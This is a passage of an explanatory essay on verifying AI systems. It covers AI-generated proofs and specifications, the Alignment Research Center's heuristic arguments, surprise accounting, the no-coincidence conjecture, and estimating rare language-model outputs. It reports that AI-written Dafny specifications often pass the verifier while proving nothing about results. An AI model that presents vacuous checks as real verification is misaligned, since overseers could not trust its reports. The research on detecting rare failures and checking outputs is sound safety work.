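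"Every possible string" is the right choice of D for these libraries because an attacker can send gibberish, although it was a poor choice for a language feature because nearly all strings are gibberish. "Exits normally" is just as clear, so both halves of the theorem have exact definitions that programmers would accept.

However, the guarantee applies only to a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, with one thread and a fixed amount of memory. As OpenNET points out, it doesn't cover errors caused by several threads running at once, libraries loaded while the program runs, or faulty hardware. It also doesn't cover whether the program does its job, so a program that ignored its input and stopped at once would satisfy the statement.

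Proving that a program does its job takes a fuller specification, and some programs have one. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows a published standard. In another experiment, it wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that the interpreter matches a formal account of how Python should behave. The proof could not show whether that account was correct, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both Claude's interpreter and CPython, the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95 per cent of cases, and the rest were known edge cases.

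Google DeepMind used a similar approach on the encryption code of the messaging app Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof that rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules. Someone who wants to know what was proved has to read only those 26,000 lines. The proofs cover properties such as forward secrecy, which means that stealing today's keys does not expose earlier messages. Cryptographers had exact definitions of such properties long before this work.

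### Could AI write the missing specifications?

As proofs get easier to produce, the specification becomes the hard part. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, say this of their work at a verification company. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, points out that verifying a property requires having a property to verify. AI systems can already write many specifications. In *AlphaProof Code*, an agent drafted them under human guidance, while other agents wrote the proofs on their own.

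Older models were unreliable at this. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) reports that 31.4 per cent of 2,727 attempts on C functions passed the checker. The rate was about 12 per cent for functions with loops. Newer systems do much better on small problems. According to an abstract reproduced by ScienceToStartup, Claude Code produced arguably valid specifications for 98.8 per cent of the problems in one benchmark.

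But passing the checker is a weak test of a specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write short programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the samples for one benchmark. Of those, 94.7 per cent made no formal claim about the program's result, and only 1.9 per cent used a definition from a separate specification, so reporting the acceptance rate alone would have been misleading. The low figure mostly reflects the instructions, which copied an earlier project and did not ask for such claims.

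Their second system always linked the program to a specification, but on two benchmarks, 11 and 15 per cent of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. Vempaty and colleagues illustrate the problem with a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result be at least 0, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes. Anyone who knows what "largest" means can spot the mistake, and an automatic check can catch it by testing whether the specification rejects known wrong answers.

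An AI system could look for the missing definition of a language model's feature by writing a short program that predicts when the feature is active, searching for passages where the prediction fails, and revising the program, much as PatternMiner revised its conjectures. If fifty lines of code matched a feature on a billion tokens, they would define the concept well enough to study it, even if no one had a word for it. C would no longer be an obstacle to proving the match, but a proof would still require a choice of D and a feasible amount of computation.

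This would work less well for a concept such as deception, where the definition has to capture what people mean. A program could match the feature perfectly and still be a bad definition of deception, because the feature might track something else, such as dialogue in crime novels. People would have to supply examples of deception and of honest text that resembles it, and decide the disputed cases.

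## Heuristic arguments: a proposed standard weaker than proof

Even with an exact specification, a proof about a large network has to allow for small errors that might all push in the same direction. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, proposes to drop this worst-case requirement and use heuristic arguments instead. A heuristic argument is an explicit estimate that treats quantities as independent until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from a simple rule. If nobody knows how two events A and B are related, estimate

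P(A and B) ≈ P(A) · P(B)

and revise the estimate when someone points out a connection. The same rule for averages is E[XY] ≈ E[X]·E[Y]. Number theorists have long reasoned this way informally. Christiano and colleagues want a program that can do it, much as Lean's kernel applies the rules of proof.

### Counting twin primes

A whole number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold with probability about 1/(ln x)². Adding this up for x below 100 million gives about 333,500 twin prime pairs.

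But whether x is prime affects the chance that x + 2 is prime. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. The probability that neither of two unrelated numbers is a multiple of 3 is ⅔ × ⅔ = 4/9. For x and x + 2 it is only ⅓, because x must leave remainder 2 when divided by 3. This multiplies the estimate by ⅓ ÷ 4/9 = ¾. Each larger prime p contributes a factor of (1 − 2/p)/(1 − 1/p)², which is slightly below 1.

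| Primes taken into account | Correction factor | Estimated pairs below 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 333,500 |
| 2 | 2 | 667,100 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.5 | 500,300 |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 1.406 | 469,000 |
| All | 1.320 | 440,368 |

The true count is 440,312, so the last estimate is off by about 0.01 per cent. Not every step improved the estimate, however. The argument about odd numbers is valid, but on its own it changed an estimate that was 24 per cent too low into one that was 52 per cent too high.

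By the same reasoning, there should be infinitely many twin primes, but nobody has proved this. In September 2026 the OpenAI researcher Weijie Su, using an internal version of GPT-6 Astra, showed that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, improving on the record of 246 set in 2014. Su told 韩 (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that the twin prime conjecture was still far from solved.

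### Estimates that a further argument overturned

The presumption of independence also predicts infinitely many pairs of primes of the form x and x + 1. We have to drop that prediction once we notice that one of the two numbers must be even, which leaves 2 and 3 as the only pair.

A less obvious failure concerns Fermat's equation, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Christiano and colleagues treat whether a number is a sum of two nth powers as independent of whether it is an nth power. The expected number of solutions for a given a is then roughly proportional to 1/a^(n−2). For n = 4, these expected numbers add up to a small total, and the estimated chance that any solution exists is 2.8 per cent. For n = 3, the total grows without limit, though very slowly, so the estimated chance is 100 per cent, with about three solutions expected for a and b up to a million.

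In fact there are no solutions for n = 3. A search up to a million would not have settled the matter, since the estimate gives a 5 per cent chance of finding nothing. The decisive argument uses a formula, known centuries before anyone proved Fermat's Last Theorem, that turns any solution into a larger one. Closer analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. Since there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the probability of a solution drops from 1 to 0.

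Such complete reversals seem unusual. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive whole numbers. The heuristic estimate, however, gives infinitely many solutions, spread very thinly. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988. The smallest solution has d = 422,481.

### What the program would have to do

Christiano and colleagues are looking for a program they call a heuristic estimator, which takes a formally defined quantity and any number of arguments about it, and outputs a best guess of its value. They list six conditions it should meet. For example, its estimate for X + Y should be the sum of its estimates for X and Y, a proof that X is at least 0 should rule out a negative estimate for X, and repeating an argument should not change the estimate.

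These conditions are harder to meet than they look. Suppose the program always chose the midpoint between the best proved bounds. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. The program would estimate ½ for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Exactly one of these products equals 1, so the four estimates should add up to 1, but they add up to 2. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that met all six conditions. Their best attempt sometimes produced probabilities below 0 or above 1.

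### A network with two hidden units

To apply the idea to a network, one can track the averages of its units and how the units vary together, layer by layer. Suppose the inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent and normally distributed (bell-shaped), with mean 0 and variance 1. The network computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂), y = ReLU(h₁ − h₂)

and the task is to estimate the average of y without running the network on any inputs. The covariance of two quantities, E[XY] − E[X]·E[Y], measures how far the presumption of independence is wrong about them.

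1. Before ReLU, the totals in the two hidden units each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6.
2. After ReLU, each unit has mean 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399 and variance ½ − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341. The covariance is a series in the old covariance ρ that begins ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π). With ρ = 0.6 these two terms give 0.179.
3. The difference h₁ − h₂ therefore has mean 0 and variance 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.179 ≈ 0.324.
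4. If the difference were normally distributed, its ReLU would have an average of 0.399 × √0.324 ≈ 0.227.

The exact answer is 0.178. Treating h₁ and h₂ as independent would have given 0.329, so including the covariance removes about two thirds of the error. The rest comes from step 4. The difference is not normally distributed, because both units output 0 35 per cent of the time, making the difference exactly 0.

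Cumulants, a sequence of quantities that starts with the means and covariances, can correct for this. Those of third and higher order measure how far a distribution departs from a normal one. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) pass cumulants up to a chosen order K through each layer, a method they call cumulant propagation. The two-unit example is a simple version with K = 2.

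### Scoring an explanation by surprise

A heuristic argument can also serve as an explanation, and the Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes a way to score it:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Both parts are measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss. The first part counts the choices that had to turn out a certain way for the explanation to work. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given the explanation. An explanation with a lower total is better.

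The worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. It looks random, but it outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of inputs.

| Explanation | Bits to state it | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

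An OR gate with random inputs outputs "true" three quarters of the time, so knowing that the last gate is an OR reduces the surprise from 1 bit per input to log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415. Once all the patterns are known, we can see that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, so the last gate always computes "A or not A". Of the three explanations, only this last one is a proof.

The score resembles the formula that Ayonrinde and Jaburi use to compare explanations, since both reward fit and penalize complexity. The third row shows a weakness of the score. The pattern of NOT gates lowers the total by only 0.08 bits, so a search that kept only large improvements would discard it, even though it is an essential part of the full explanation.

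The center also tried a heuristic explanation on the networks that Gross and colleagues had trained to find the largest of several numbers. The explanation roughly followed one of their proofs but estimated the errors instead of bounding them. The resulting estimate was much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guaranteed minimums, but unlike them, an estimate can be too high.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

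This programme assumes that striking behaviour has an explanation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a similar general principle, that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11 per cent of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect to find out why.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into an exact conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every gate can be run backward. Such a circuit C takes 3n bits to 3n bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If their outputs were random, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,000 such outputs. The chance of getting none would be roughly e^(−1024), or 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

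Some circuits do have the property, and for a clear reason. A circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones. The conjecture is that there is always a reason that a computer can check. More exactly, there is an efficient checking program V that takes a circuit and a string of advice, such that

- for every circuit with property P, some reasonably short advice makes V accept;
- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no such advice does.

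"Efficient" and "reasonably short" mean polynomial in the size of the circuit. Advice that V accepts is evidence rather than proof, because V may accept some circuits that lack the property. If V had to be correct about every circuit, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Most complexity theorists doubt that equality, which would mean that every tautology of propositional logic has a short proof.

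An earlier version was about circuits that always output 1. The center abandoned it partly because a checker could succeed without any explanation, by running the circuit on a few random inputs. Sampling doesn't work for property P when n is large, because an exception may be too rare to find.

The conjecture appears to be still open as of late 2026. The center suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has the property by chance. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that a slightly weakened form, together with a plausible extra assumption, implies much stronger versions of itself. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) propose using random neural networks in place of circuits. They prove that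 wide random networks have nearly independent outputs exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages 0 on normally distributed inputs. ReLU averages 0.399 on such inputs, so it meets the condition only after 0.399 is subtracted from its output.

A refutation might lead the center to lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense and to look for another research direction.

### Rare outputs of language models

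The practical case for heuristic arguments is strongest for rare events. A model that does something disastrous once in a billion uses will eventually do it if enough people use the model, but a test on a million random inputs will most likely miss it.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compares four methods for estimating how often a small transformer's highest-probability next token is a particular, very rare one, when the inputs come from a known distribution. Two of the methods use importance sampling. They sample inputs that are likely to produce the token more often than the original distribution would, then weight each input to correct for this. An input sampled 1,000 times too often counts as one thousandth of an input. The other two methods fit a distribution to the model's activations on ordinary inputs and extrapolate it to the rare event.

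The table shows the average error across eight kinds of input, such as English, Spanish and hexadecimal text, in two sets of tests.

| Method | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: the same guess every time | 6.47 | 6.87 |
| Extrapolation, simple | 5.77 | 6.12 |
| Extrapolation, quadratic | 3.82 | 4.94 |
| Importance sampling, gradient-based | 2.22 | 3.23 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 3.29 | 3.16 |

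All four methods beat the baseline, but this is only modest support for heuristic arguments. Importance sampling, which works by finding inputs that trigger the output, did best. The extrapolation methods, which are closer to the center's proposal, did worse.

A later paper, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), explains why importance sampling and extrapolation give wrong estimates. Importance sampling often finds no triggering input for the rarest tokens, so its estimate is zero. Extrapolation tends to overestimate because it transforms the activations to be uncorrelated and then treats them as independent. Uncorrelated variables can still be dependent. For example, if x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then x and x² are uncorrelated, even though x determines x². The presumption of independence was wrong for these activations. The paper's own method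 splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones, much as a one-in-a-million event can be split into six successive one-in-ten events.

### Beating random sampling

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center settled on a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. The goal is based on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. The talk *Low probability estimation* says that, under this principle, whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, some algorithm that works from the network's structure can estimate it at least as well.

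The best evidence so far comes from 2026 work on cumulant propagation by Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, who tested it on networks with random weights, 256 units per layer and normally distributed inputs. They estimated the true averages from about 17 billion samples per network. With two hidden layers, their best methods had a mean squared error about 1,000 times lower than random sampling with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, the methods started to do worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order.

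They also proved a theorem for networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions. When the target squared error ε² is small enough, their algorithm needs on the order of n/ε² steps for a network of width n, while sampling needs n²/ε². At any fixed depth, the algorithm therefore needs fewer steps than sampling if the network is wide enough.

The advantage was clearest for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether its input exceeded 3, and compared their method with 5,695 random samples, which take about as much computation. Once an event's probability falls below 1 in 5,695, sampling does worse than guessing zero. Their method's relative error was under 30 per cent for events 100 times rarer than that (about 1 in 570,000), and it beat every baseline until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

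Since the estimates can be differentiated, they can also be used to train a network. In a small experiment, a network 8 units wide learned to imitate a random one 16 units wide without running on a sample. It learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training, perhaps because the method's guarantees hold only for random weights and training makes the weights less random. If someone solved this problem, a network could learn to avoid a disaster that had never occurred in its training.

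That is a big step from the present results. A trained network is interesting because its weights are not random, and Wu and colleagues think that estimating its behaviour would probably require access to its whole training history. They acknowledge that the general conjecture is bold. It would mean, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the networks' strategies, without having them play.

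### Can anyone rely on an estimate that may be overturned?

For unfamiliar concepts, the proposal has an advantage over asking a judge for a label, because a correlation between two units changes the estimate whether or not anyone has a word for what they represent. The center is not seeking explanations that people can understand, because it thinks it unsafe to assume that the structures that matter for safety will be understandable. The proposal also doesn't require a network's behaviour to be exactly regular, since the output is an estimate.

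The estimator still needs an exactly defined quantity to estimate. The rare-output experiments had one because they used an artificial source of text and a single target token. "The chance that this assistant gives disastrous advice" has no such definition, so missing specifications are as much of a problem for heuristic estimates as for proof. Wu and colleagues list inputs from real data, which have no formula, as an open challenge.

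The possibility of revision is less damaging than it first seems. The center hopes to reach robust conclusions by searching thoroughly for structure, which is how number theorists came to trust the twin prime estimate. Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, and thought they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than three quarters of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, and it shows only that convincing heuristic arguments are easy to find. An argument that would revise the first estimate can be much harder to find, as in the case n = 3 of Fermat's equation.

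Selective arguments are a more serious danger. Suppose a quantity is the sum of 100 unknown numbers, each +1 or −1, and half of them are +1. The estimate starts at 0, which is correct. Someone then submits 50 valid proofs, one for each +1, and none for the −1s. The estimate rises to 50, which is wrong.

Christiano and colleagues accept that someone who looks for misleading arguments will usually find some. They reply that a good enough argument should be stable, meaning that once an estimator has it, adding any others should barely change the estimate. They think the argument about twin primes is stable, because a large revision would be a major surprise in number theory. In the center's plan for neural networks, the arguments would come from an optimization process that minimizes total surprise, rather than from a person trying to prove a point. This makes deliberate selection less likely,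 but nobody has yet built an estimator with the stability they describe, so they can only hope the method will work this way.

Random sampling can independently check the estimates, but only for events common enough to appear in the sample. Christiano and colleagues themselves regard 1,000 successful random tests as more convincing than a heuristic argument that a circuit nearly always outputs 1. Checking for a one-in-a-billion failure this way would take a great deal of computation, so people would have to rely most on heuristic estimates for rare failures, where the estimates are hardest to test.
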